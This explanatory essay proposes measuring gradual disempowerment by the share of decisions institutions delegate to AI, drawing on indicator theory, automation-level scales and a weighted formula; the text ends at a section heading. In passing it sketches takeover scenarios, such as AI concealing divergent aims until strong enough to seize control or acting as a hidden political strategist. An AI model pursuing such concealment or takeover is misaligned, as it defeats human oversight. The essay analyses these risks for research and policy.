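# Measuring gradual disempowerment by how much is delegated to AI

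## Gradual disempowerment and the use of warning indicators

Gradual disempowerment is the possible slow loss of human influence over economies, states and culture as AI systems replace human labour and judgement, without any sudden seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed the concept through six linked claims. The central idea is that institutions have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without people.

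Suppose a grocery wholesaler lets an AI system choose its suppliers. The system gets better prices than the purchasing staff did, so a year later the firm also has it set selling prices and rank job applicants. A benefits agency in the same city has a backlog and gives the simple claims to an AI system, which clears them overnight. Its error rate is lower than the clerks', so the agency gives it the harder claims too. At the local court, judges in small civil cases first use AI to summarize cases and later to draft rulings, most of which they sign unchanged. The managers could defend each of these steps with figures on cost or accuracy. Yet a supplier who loses the wholesaler's business, a claimant whose benefit stops and a tenant who loses in court have all been affected by decisions that no person thought much about, and the staff who might once have explained or reversed those decisions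 have moved to other work. If most of the city's institutions do the same, its people may still own the firms and elect the government but have little say in what either does.

Most writing about AI catastrophe pictures something quicker. An AI system has aims that differ from its makers', or several such systems do; they conceal this until they are strong enough, and then take control in a short time. None of that has to happen to the wholesaler, the agency or the court. Their systems may do exactly what the buyers asked of them, and it would be hard to name the date on which the city lost control. It might not feel like a loss, either. In the milder form of the scenario, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer in absolute terms while their share of influence shrinks, so that output and tax receipts could look healthy the whole way down. (In the harsher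 form, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs inside an economy that is rich on paper.)

The idea of gradual disempowerment reached a general audience in October 2026 with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, in which one researcher calls it "a civilization-scale problem". Methods for measuring it have lagged behind this attention. In April, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) wrote in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the policy research organisation RAND, that "no widely accepted metrics exist" for tracking the erosion of human decision-making, and they offered a mathematical model as a start. They also explain that metrics matter so much here because no single change along the way looks catastrophic, so there may never be an event that makes people stop and look.

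### Adoption, delegation and exposure

Gradual disempowerment is a structural risk, meaning one that arises when many ordinary uses of AI change institutions and incentives. By contrast, misuse, such as a criminal having a chatbot write scam letters, has a culprit to look for, and malfunction, such as a benefits system misreading dates of birth, has a faulty part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research on general-purpose AI, classes risks that are neither misuse nor malfunction as systemic and traces them to "widespread deployment across society and the economy". This category is close to structural risk, and its link to widespread deployment suggests why the amount of deployment might be worth measuring.

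Exactly what to count is less obvious. Adoption is any use of AI by a person or organisation. Delegation is narrower. It means letting an AI system make a decision or take an action that a person would otherwise have made or taken. A solicitor who has a chatbot correct the grammar of a letter has adopted AI but delegated almost nothing.

Adoption and delegation can differ widely. If all two hundred people in an office use AI to polish their prose, adoption is complete but almost nothing has been delegated. A lender with four employees, one of whom oversees an AI system that approves or refuses every loan, has an adoption rate of 25 percent by headcount but has delegated every lending decision. A survey of whether people use AI at work would rank the office above the lender, even though the lender has handed far more decision-making to AI.

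In the study of disasters, exposure means how much of what people depend on is open to a hazard, as distinct from how likely or how severe the harm is. For example, the number of houses on a flood plain measures exposure, but it can't be used to predict whether the river will flood or how deep the water would be. If a town builds five hundred more houses on the plain, its exposure goes up even though the river has not changed.

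### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Economists classify statistics by when they change relative to an event, usually the start or end of a recession. Leading indicators change before the event. Building permit applications are one example, because developers who expect a downturn stop applying months before construction slows. Coincident indicators, such as industrial output, change during the event, and lagging indicators, such as unemployment, change after it.

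Unemployment lags behind the economy because employers are slow to lay people off and slow to hire. When orders fall, they first cut overtime and leave vacancies open, and they lay people off only once the slump looks likely to last. When orders return, they give existing staff longer hours before hiring. The American recession that began in December 2007 ended in June 2009, but unemployment kept rising until October of that year, when it reached 10 percent. Anyone using the unemployment rate to tell whether the economy was still shrinking would have been months behind.

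An indicator is "lagging" only relative to a particular event. Unemployment lags a fall in output. But if a minister is worried about people being out of work, the unemployment figures lag only by the few weeks statisticians need to compile them, because they measure that problem directly.

An indicator's timing matters most when somebody intends to act on it. A trigger is a value of an indicator, fixed in advance, at which an agreed action is taken. For example, under American law, extra weeks of unemployment benefits become available in a state once its unemployment rate passes a set level. Triggers are attractive because they let people decide what to do before they are under pressure to do nothing. But a trigger based on a lagging indicator will go off late, however carefully the threshold was chosen.

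AI developers already use triggers based on capability, meaning what a model can do in tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company safety policies, quotes one developer's plan to run "early warning evaluations" on its strongest models. These have an "alert threshold", a score at which the company should expect that a model may reach a dangerous level of ability before the next round of tests. The review gave the company half marks for risk monitoring and recommended that it also watch indicators other than capability. Adoption is an obvious candidate, although it has a bad reputation as an indicator.

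### Why adoption figures usually count as late

In *GDPval*, a paper from OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) point out that electricity, aeroplanes and computers each took years or decades to spread through the economy because regulations, habits and procedures had to change first. They conclude that adoption rates, usage patterns and GDP growth attributed to AI are informative but are "lagging indicators of AI impacts".

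Their alternative is to test the models directly on paid work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, across 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared unlabeled work by a model and a human expert. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in 47.6 percent of the comparisons. A survey of businesses in the same months could have established how many were using such models, but not how much of their work the models could already do, which is what someone trying to see ahead would want to know.

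The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives estimates of the adoption delay that differ a good deal by field. AI coding assistants reached widespread use among software developers within one to four years of release, whereas medical systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need a further three to five years for regulatory approval, training and integration into clinical routine. Experts also disagree about whether the gap will close. Some expect firms to adopt AI faster once they see rivals profit from it, and others think that organisations and regulators need years however the technology develops. This disagreement makes adoption figures a worse warning indicator than the length of the delay alone would, because a forecaster could correct for a steady three-year lag but not for one that might be one year or eight and may be shrinking.

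Patwardhan and colleagues were concerned with jobs and output. If the worry is a takeover, a late warning indicator could be useless, as Kokotajlo (2020) had argued some years earlier in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argued that people should care about the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI capability would lead to both faster economic growth and a point of no return, but the same capabilities need not produce both, and the two need not follow after the same delay. An AI system that costs a million dollars a day to run is far too expensive to replace office workers, but it might be worth the price to a political faction as its hidden strategist. Speeding up the whole economy requires designing products and building factories, which takes years, while politics and war can move faster. As a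 historical parallel, he noted that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world economic growth did not really pick up until about 1850.

Kokotajlo thought it entirely possible that the point of no return would come during the acceleration of growth or years after it. He claimed only that the connection is too loose to rely on. He was also objecting to the use of GDP, which should respond to AI later than adoption does, because a firm has to buy an AI system and put it to work before its output can rise. The objection is somewhat weaker for adoption or revenue, but it still applies because the expensive strategist in his example would have a single customer.

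Something similar has since happened on a smaller scale. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit critical weaknesses in the operating systems and browsers that most computers use, and the company did not plan to release it to the general public. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported this alongside Anthropic's annualised revenue, which had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion. Someone watching the revenue would have seen that the company was growing very quickly, but could not have told from it that the company had such a model, because the money came from products already on sale.

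A company could also keep its best model secret. In *Beyond benchmarks*, Mogensen and Stockton report that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, worries about a developer selling products only slightly better than its rivals' while using much stronger systems internally to build the next generation. A dangerous acceleration could then be well under way before the public saw any evidence of it. Cotra would like companies to publish their highest internal test scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, even when they aren't launching anything.

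Besides test scores, Cotra would track two measures of delegation: the fraction of changes to a company's own software that AI systems both write and review, with people mostly absent from both steps, and how much higher-level decision-making authority the company gives to AI systems in practice. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly proposes dashboards of leading indicators that would include, "where feasible", the extent to which autonomous agents work in critical or safety-relevant processes. So even people who want early warning of fast AI progress have some use for figures on what organisations delegate, though mainly as clues to the speed of AI research or the approach of a takeoff.

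The case against adoption figures is strong for any danger that a capable model could cause before many people have bought it. It is less clear that the figures lag when the feared harm is the handing over of decisions itself, as it is for the wholesaler, the agency and the court. A model that sits unused in a laboratory, however capable, takes no decisions away from them, and their situation changes only as they give decisions up. Delegation might therefore play the role here that the unemployment rate plays for the minister. But the count might still come too late if the damage is done before anyone can add up the decisions.

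## The argument that deployment is itself the hazard

If gradual disempowerment happens by people giving up decisions, a count of the decisions they have given up ought to track it as it happens. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need human labour and judgement.
2. Delegation to AI removes that need.
3. How much influence people then lose depends on what they have handed over, not on what models could do in a laboratory.
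4. The delegation share, meaning the fraction of a defined set of decisions, transactions or functions that people have delegated to AI, therefore measures exposure without a lag.

Every step of the argument except the last draws on Kulveit and colleagues. They hold that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees it. People keep these systems responsive explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems depend on human work and thought. As AI does more of the work, both kinds of influence weaken. AI would also pursue whatever harmful outcomes these systems already reward, more effectively than people can. Problems in one system would spread to others, as when a company spends its profits on lobbying. If enough systems drift away from what people want at the same time, people end up unable to command resources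 or influence outcomes.

The step about timing is inferred from this argument, not part of it. But Kulveit and colleagues do ask for the right sort of figures, including the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount of money those systems spend unsupervised.

### Whether institutions serve people because they need them

A government that relies on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has to keep them productive and fairly willing. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in attributing much of the growth of responsive government to this dependence, and they explain mass schooling and wider political rights partly by the state's need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers. The economy also depends on people, as both consumers and workers. Consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of American GDP, and labour has received about 60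 percent of GDP for over a century. There has also been a limit on how harmful a culture could become, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an outside reader's rough notes on the paper, calls this cultural argument a great point.

Oil-rich countries are the nearest thing to a test of this argument. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and hardly needs to tax its people. In such countries, citizens tend to take less part in politics, and the government can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. That fits the argument well, but it doesn't show that a government's dependence on its people is the only factor. Norway had a working democracy when it found oil in 1969 and still has one, so the first step of the argument needs the word "partly".

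A more awkward objection is that institutions may never have served most people well, or may have stopped doing so before AI arrived. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. Others dispute their reading, partly because rich and middle-income Americans agree on most questions. The public's ability to notice and resist a loss of influence may also have declined. In a government survey, the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19 percent in 2017 to 28 percent in 2023. On this view, weak institutions and a distracted public help cause heavy delegation, and models of disempowerment that list them only as effects have the order wrong.

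Kulveit and colleagues anticipate some of this. They claim only that some mechanisms keep present institutions from drifting further, not that these institutions are just or satisfy everyone. That weaker claim is enough to sustain the argument. A government that ignores the majority on tax policy still has to keep the roads open and pay its police, and AI might remove even this minimal constraint.

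The objection weakens the measurement more than the theory. Suppose two benefits agencies each delegate 30 percent of their decisions to AI. One has a working appeals process and a legislature that questions it, while the other stopped answering letters years ago. The public has much more influence over the first agency, even though the delegated share is the same. And if the second agency becomes less responsive after it buys an AI system, the cause may be the system or the continuation of the earlier trend. Anyone using delegation figures would need some record of how the institution treated people beforehand.

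### Whether delegation removes the need for people

An institution needs its staff to be willing to do their work. A soldier may refuse to fire on a crowd, a clerk may resign or talk to a newspaper, and a workforce may strike, so whoever is in charge has to stay on tolerable terms with them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems, if a state succeeds in controlling them, don't build their own power bases or challenge orders out of personal conviction. That will attract some governments, but it also removes the check that human staff place on those in charge.

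For the same reason, obedient AI would not solve the problem. In an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, discussed the argument that people can lose control even if every AI follows its instructions exactly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, also expects people to grant AI more and more power in a vicious cycle after developers have aligned it with its users. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that essay replied that gradual disempowerment is just the kind of problem that corrigible AI, meaning AI that accepts correction from its overseers, bears on. That seems right for the overseers. The director of a benefits agency that uses a corrigible system can still change the agency's policy, but the clerks and claimants whose cooperation the director used to need do not regain the influence this gave them.

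A better objection comes from economic history. Earlier machines took over tasks without making people unnecessary, because somebody still had to do the rest of the job, and that part often became more valuable. Calculators took over arithmetic, for example, but engineers still had to know which calculations to do. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI may eventually do the rest of the job as well, and illustrate this with a simple model in which the fraction of tasks only people can do falls steadily to zero. In the model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

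If that is roughly how things go, the second step is too simple. When the delegation share is low, people might gain bargaining power because the work left to them is scarce and valuable. They would lose that power only later, and perhaps quickly. A rise in the share from 5 to 10 percent could therefore have the opposite effect on them from a rise from 75 to 80 percent. Wage data would also give poor warning, because wages would look most reassuring shortly before they fell.

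In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, raises a different objection to the argument. He accepts that AI could erode human influence but thinks a smooth decline is improbable. He objects that gradual scenarios include only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss of influence makes the next more likely. They leave out the feedback that would slow or reverse the process, so they show the public as a bystander.

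Jedlička argues that social mechanisms are missing, by which he means recurrent processes through which people and institutions shape how a technology spreads and what it does. People act on what they believe about AI, right or wrong, much as depositors who believe a sound bank is about to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. They organise, as the Luddites did when they broke power looms in 1811 and 1812. Early choices get locked in, and countries with different institutions adopt at different speeds. Some people grow attached to AI systems, while others feel that AI threatens a freedom and resist to recover it. Jedlička expects these mechanisms to make the path branch, reverse or jump. They may even take effect before the technology arrives. He uses "social singularity" for an abrupt change in society caused by the expectation of very powerful AI, whether or not it ever arrives.

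Jedlička overstates a little when he says the scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback. Kulveit and colleagues consider countermeasures and argue that they can backfire. For instance, if a state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people gain money but come to depend on the goodwill of a state that no longer relies on their taxes. Jedlička is right, however, that they discuss revolt only briefly. They suggest that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it matters, but they say little more.

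A reply on their behalf would be that resistance depends on the resisters being needed. The American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 won limits on the use of AI partly because the studios could not yet make scripts without them. A strike by people whose work AI already does would not halt that work. Jedlička himself notes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. He also allows that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupts it. So resistance probably has its best chance while the delegation share is still low, which is some reason to measure it.

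Jedlička's critique applies most strongly to forecasting. If he is right, researchers should not extrapolate five years of delegation figures to 2040, because a backlash could change the trend, and publishing a figure might help to cause one. The latest figure would still fairly describe what people had delegated on that date. His point about countries also counts against using a single global figure, which could stay flat while delegation fell in one country and rose sharply in another. Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic about such differences. They argue that if some countries hold back, the strongest economies may end up being the ones where people have least influence.

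### Whether the risk arises in use or in the laboratory

On this argument, a model can become more hazardous just by being given more decisions to make. A human caseworker handles some hundreds of decisions, and appeals, audits and courts developed around that pace. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* that an AI system can process millions, and nobody can meaningfully review each one. An agency's reviewers can cope if it gives such a system a hundred cases, but not if it gives the same system every case, even though the system is no more capable. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues assume throughout that the models do what their users want, and they argue that this type of harm can arise with current systems.

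The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are among the best-known sceptics about AI catastrophe, also focus on deployment. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they say they think people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. A follow-up that September, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restates their central claim that risks and benefits come when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They conclude that society has many chances to shape the outcome and can worry less about how fast capabilities grow.

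They disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about speed and control. They say AI has to pass through four stages: developers build models, developers turn them into products, users learn to work with them, and finally organisations and laws change, which can take decades. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology. They also warn that people who have access to AI don't necessarily use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day. Most American doctors reported using AI, but only about 12 percent used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. And they don't think it is especially hard to keep AI systems under control, even unaligned ones.

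The usage figures are already old, and software teams have since let AI agents draft a rapidly growing part of their code. But even if diffusion stayed slow, that would not count against the third step. It would only predict that the delegation share is low and rising slowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, adds that effects that are gradual at first may not keep resembling those of past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

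The disagreement about control is partly about what the word means. Narayanan and Kapoor mean that people can stop AI systems from doing what their operators don't want. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether the public can still influence the operators. A firm could have perfect control of its software while its workers and customers had no control over the firm. The "normal" future may also involve a lot of delegation. According to *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, Narayanan expects AI to take over most decisions even from a chief executive, with Tim Cook, long the head of Apple, as the example. A delegation index would be very high in that world, but whether people had lost anything would depend on how much they could still influence through the decisions left to them.

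The third step has an exception, which Kulveit and colleagues themselves describe under the name "anticipatory disinvestment". Firms and individuals stop building skills that they expect AI to take over. If school-leavers decide that AI will soon do all translation, they don't train as translators, and the supply of human translators begins to shrink while people still do most of the work. The loss starts with a belief about future capability, so a count of delegated translations would miss it at first. Jedlička's social singularity is the same kind of effect, except that the expectation might produce resistance instead of surrender.

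### One adoption series, two kinds of risk

The same figures can give late warning of one danger and timely warning of another, because some risks depend mainly on capability and others mainly on how much people have delegated. If C is capability (what the best models can do) and D is the delegation share, the first kind of risk can be written as f(C) and the second as g(D). The only assumption needed is that both functions are increasing.

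Suppose AI learns to settle another 10 percent of a benefits agency's cases correctly every year, and the agency hands over each portion four years after AI first becomes able to settle it. The delegated share, D(t), then equals C(t − 4), the share AI could settle correctly four years earlier.

| Year | Cases AI could settle (C) | Cases the agency has delegated (D) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
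| 5 | 50% | 10% |
| 9 | 90% | 50% |

Suppose that models good enough to settle half the cases are also good enough to help a small gang break into hospital computers. That danger arrives in year 5, when the agency's delegation share is 10 percent and looks harmless. The share reaches 50 percent in year 9, four years too late to warn the hospitals. Suppose also that once the agency has delegated half its cases, it has too few caseworkers left to look into complaints, and claimants lose any real chance of changing a decision. That harm arrives in year 9, just as the share reaches 50 percent.

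People who make this argument treat capability as the leading indicator because it passed 50 percent four years before deployment did. It gives reliable warning only while that delay stays at four years.

Computer attacks belong under f(C). Kapoor and Narayanan themselves distinguish them from effects on jobs in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), because effects on jobs have to wait for organisations to change how they work and attackers don't. Help with biological weapons also belongs under f(C), although they stress that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical know-how. A seizure of power by a model that its developer has never released belongs under f(C) too.

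The function g(D) covers the slow losses: a public that can't contest government decisions because there are too many of them, a state that no longer needs its taxpayers, and an organisation whose staff have forgotten how to do the job. Most of what Kulveit and colleagues describe is of this kind.

Several risks require both capability and delegation. A government that wants to repress its population with automated police needs systems able to do the work, and it has to replace human officers with them. A model trying to take control could do so more easily if people had already put it in charge of payments and power stations. Delegation can also increase capability. If AI systems do more of the research inside an AI company, the next models may arrive sooner and raise capability for everybody.

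A few harms from deployment barely show up in the delegation share of the institution they affect. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe people using AI to send an agency huge numbers of plausible comments on a proposed rule. Something similar happened without AI after the 2020 American election, when activists sent so many public records requests that Maricopa County, Arizona, had to move staff away from running elections. An agency flooded this way may have delegated nothing to AI, and its share would start to rise only when it bought an AI system to sort the incoming mail.

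### Exposure, overhang and the time left to act

Even for the risks under g(D), a delegation share measures only exposure. Risk also depends on hazard (the harmful event and how likely it is) and vulnerability (how badly people suffer if it happens). For example, two agencies may each delegate 60 percent of their decisions, so their exposure is equal. The first has an accurate system and caseworkers who could take over within a week. The second is at much greater risk because its system is erratic and it has dismissed its caseworkers.

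A higher share of decisions delegated to AI can also be an improvement. In *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, Collins (2026) notes that since the psychologist Paul Meehl compared statistical prediction with human judgement in 1954, researchers have found areas where statistical prediction does better. Collins has argued for handing over more decisions for that reason, but still worries about where the process ends. Counting decisions does not show whether AI is extending people's abilities or displacing their influence, and Kulveit and colleagues list telling the two apart as an unsolved problem.

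The claim that deployment is itself the hazard is about right for relative disempowerment but too strong for absolute disempowerment. Each decision that passes to an AI system from a person who had real discretion over it is a small part of the relative harm, so the delegation share comes close to measuring that harm. For absolute disempowerment, the share is closer to a measure of exposure. Kulveit and colleagues imagine AI-run businesses outbidding people for land and energy, or markets that stop supplying things that only people need. Tracking those outcomes would also mean watching the price of food and housing.

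The share can also change suddenly. In year 5 of the example, AI could settle 50 percent of the cases, but the agency had delegated only 10 percent. A budget cut or a new minister might lead the agency to delegate the other 40 percent within a few months, without any advance in AI, and a reader of the year 5 figure would have had no warning. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that rapid adoption is easier than it used to be. People took up the internet slowly in the 1990s because computers were expensive and connections were poor, whereas a new AI capability reaches users as soon as it is released. They still expect organisations to change slowly, and users of AI agents do seem to grant them less autonomy than the models could handle. Publishing C beside D would at least show the size of the gap.

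The hardest objection is that by the time the figure is high, nobody may be able to act on it. When unemployment rises, a minister can still cut taxes or pay for training, but a rise in delegation might take away the means of responding to it. By the time an agency's delegated share reaches 50 percent, the people who could run it without AI may have left, and the minister may be relying on the same systems for advice. Kulveit and colleagues add that limits on AI mean giving up some of its benefits, and that the greater those benefits are, the harder firms will try to get around the limits.

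Delegation to AI may be hard to reverse even when the share of decisions delegated is low. Jedlička's example of lock-in is the railway gauge. The United States had more than twenty incompatible track widths before the Civil War, and the Union's victory did much to settle which one became standard. After such a choice, routines and sunk costs make it hard to change, whether or not it was the best option. An agency that rebuilds its records around one company's AI system may be locked into that system while it still delegates only 5 percent of its decisions.

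The measure can warn of losses as well as record them, because institutions delegate at different times. A share that is a coincident indicator for the first agency to delegate is a leading indicator for the others, which can see what happened to complaints and staffing at 30 percent before they get there. The same holds inside one organisation. The wholesaler let AI choose its suppliers a year before it let AI rank job applicants, and someone counting decisions would have had that year to ask whether the second step was wise. Whether a year is enough depends on how fast the share is growing and how long a response takes.

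## What counts as a delegated decision, and how to compute a share

Organisations that "use AI" differ in how much they delegate to it. A benefits agency delegates almost nothing if its clerks never open the AI system it bought, or if they use it only to look up rules or summarize letters and then decide each claim themselves. It delegates to some degree if the system drafts decisions that take effect once a clerk approves them. It delegates fully if the system grants and refuses claims with no clerk involved.

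Adoption statistics don't separate these situations. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that 20.2 percent of firms used AI in 2025, up from 14.2 percent in 2024 and 8.7 percent in 2023 (OECD, 2026). A firm that asked a chatbot for slogans in 2024 and let AI set all its prices in 2025 would count as an AI user in both years, so its increased delegation would not change the figure.

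The figure also counts firms, not people or decisions. About half of large firms (52.0 percent) used AI, compared with 17.4 percent of small ones, and there are so many small firms that the average is close to their rate. The OECD adoption rates cover only firms with ten or more employees and exclude financial services, so a four-person lender that lets AI decide every loan would be left out for both reasons. The rate also depends on the sample and the wording of the question. In a separate OECD survey that reached small and medium-sized firms through online platforms, 61 percent reported using at least one application with AI in it, according to Inc. Arabia's *OECD report 61 percent of SMEs use AI*. Official statistics for 2025 put the rate at 17 percent for small firms and 30 percent for medium-sized ones.

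### Grades of delegation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, set out ten levels at which a person and a computer can divide a decision. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer recommends one course of action, and at level 5, in the wording of the aviation safety site SKYbrary, it carries out the recommendation "when and if the human approves". At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto. From level 7 up, the computer acts without waiting for the person. At level 7 it always tells the person afterwards, at level 8 it tells the person only if asked, and at level 9 it decides whether to tell anyone. At level 10 it ignores people altogether.

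A pilot scheme in Utah moves one kind of decision most of the way up this scale in stages. In October 2026 the state began letting an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribe creams and other topical acne treatments to adults. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient gets it (level 5). For roughly the next 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards (level 7). After that, a doctor checks only a weekly sample (roughly level 8). ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which draws on the company's announcement, gives the sample as 10 percent of each month's prescriptions. Doctors would also review every case with a side effect and every case the system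 refers to them, but they would never see most of the rest. Before each move to a looser stage, the system and the doctors must agree in 95 percent of cases, there must be no serious adverse events, and the state must consent in writing.

The system need not improve between stages, because only its permissions change. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, generalize this point by treating autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An observer can read the agent's logs and switch it off, but can't otherwise change its course. Usage data fits their view. Anthropic found that the median chat session that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth with its model Claude, while the median session in Claude Code, a tool built mainly for programmers,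 took a single instruction. Across all kinds of output, users left more to Claude in Claude Code than in chat, even when both products ran the same model.

So a capability test can't determine the grade. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) proposes inspecting an agent's code instead, and scoring it for impact and oversight. Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't show how people and agents interact. They would have an agent attempt a task alone, then with increasing help from a user until it succeeds. But that measures the least supervision the agent needs, which is close to a capability test. A delegation share depends on how much supervision the agency actually gives the agent, which has to come from the agency's records.

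Giving a whole task a single level of automation can also hide differences between its stages. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and carrying out the choice, each with its own level of automation. An acne patient in Utah photographs their face, and the AI system analyses the pictures and picks a treatment. Even for the first 100 patients, a doctor is involved only in approving that choice. Doctronic, another company, runs a Utah pilot for repeat prescriptions that began with the same kind of approval. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that doctors were in the loop "but the AI is still doing all the work". *The autonomy paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026)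 describes other settings, where the person chooses from a shortlist that AI has already drawn up.

Who starts a task also matters, and *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) grades this separately from who carries the task out. A system that answers the claims it receives has less authority than one that can open an investigation into a claimant, even if a clerk approves the result in both cases.

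Some specialists would abandon such scales. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a position paper by the engineer David Kaber, say they have "questionable predictive value" and doubt that they help anyone design highly automated systems. If they are right, we shouldn't infer from "level 5" how carefully a doctor reads a prescription before approving it. But the scale can still record who could have stopped a decision, and computing a delegation share requires little more than that.

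### The formula and a worked example

Once each decision has a grade, the delegation share is a weighted average:

delegation share = Σ (wᵢ × dᵢ) ÷ Σ wᵢ

Here i runs over every decision in a defined set, such as all the decisions a bank made in one year. The degree of delegation, dᵢ, ranges from 0, if a person makes decision i, to 1, if AI makes it alone. The weight, wᵢ, is how much the decision counts. If every weight is 1, the share is the average degree of delegation.

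Suppose a bank makes three kinds of decision, and AI either settles a decision alone or plays no part in it.

| Decision | Number | Value of each | Total value | Settled by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card approvals | 1,000,000 | $50 | $50 million | 100% |
| Mortgages | 2,000 | $300,000 | $600 million | 20% |
| Strategic decisions | 5 | $500 million | $2,500 million | 0% |

AI settles 99.8 percent of decisions by count (1,000,400 of 1,002,005) and 5.4 percent by value ($170 million of $3,150 million), and both figures are correct.

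Now suppose the bank hands the remaining mortgage decisions to AI, which is a large change for anyone who wants to buy a house. The share by count rises only from 99.8 percent to just under 100, while the share by value rises from 5.4 to 20.6 percent. Weighting by value therefore looks better, but the share by value can also fall when the bank has taken nothing back from AI. If the bank had instead made a sixth strategic decision itself, the share would have fallen from 5.4 to 4.7 percent.

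Weighting by money also measures the stakes for the bank, not the customer. A $300,000 mortgage is a small matter to the bank, but it is probably the largest contract the customer will ever sign. Another option is to weight decisions by the number of people they affect. If each strategic decision, such as closing a group of branches, affects 100,000 people, and each card approval or mortgage affects one, the delegated share is 66.6 percent. Anyone who chooses the weights after seeing the data can get almost any answer, so whoever publishes a total should fix the weights beforehand. For most purposes, separate figures for cards (100 percent), mortgages (20 percent) and strategy (0 percent) are more useful than the total, because they show which decisions the bank has handed over.

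Stakes depend partly on whether anyone can undo the decision. If a firm's AI system pays a $900 invoice twice, the firm can ask for the money back. If an agency's system wrongly withholds $900 from a claimant, the agency can pay it later, but by then the claimant may have lost their flat. A measure can allow for this by multiplying each weight by a number between 0 and 1, higher for decisions that are harder to reverse. With 0.1 for card approvals, 0.5 for mortgages and 1 for strategic decisions, the bank's share by value drops from 5.4 to 2.3 percent.

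Those multipliers are guesses, and a weighted sum treats each decision as independent of the others. In practice, a million decisions by a single model are more likely to go wrong together than a million decisions by several hundred clerks. A bank can easily correct one wrongly refused card payment, but it can't correct 40,000 as easily if a faulty model refuses them all on the same evening.

The example also avoids the most difficult number in the formula, the degree of delegation (d) when a person approves what AI proposes. Sheridan and Verplank's levels are in order, but the steps between them aren't necessarily equal, so dividing the level by ten would give a precise figure that means very little. For the first 100 acne patients, d might be close to 0 because no prescription goes out without a doctor's consent, or close to 1 because AI proposes every prescription and doctors seldom disagree.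 In earlier cases, clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations, according to the company's figures in ASCO AI in Oncology. The right value depends on whether the doctor really reviews the case.

Where nobody has measured that, it is safer to publish both a strict share, which counts only the decisions that AI settles alone, and a broad share, which also counts those that a person approves. For the acne system's prescriptions to its first 100 patients, the strict share is 0 percent and the broad share is 100 percent. From the 101st patient, both are 100 percent. The gap between the shares is the fraction of decisions that a person approves, and it can close quickly, as in Utah, where closing it takes only a letter from the state.

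### Where one decision ends and the next begins

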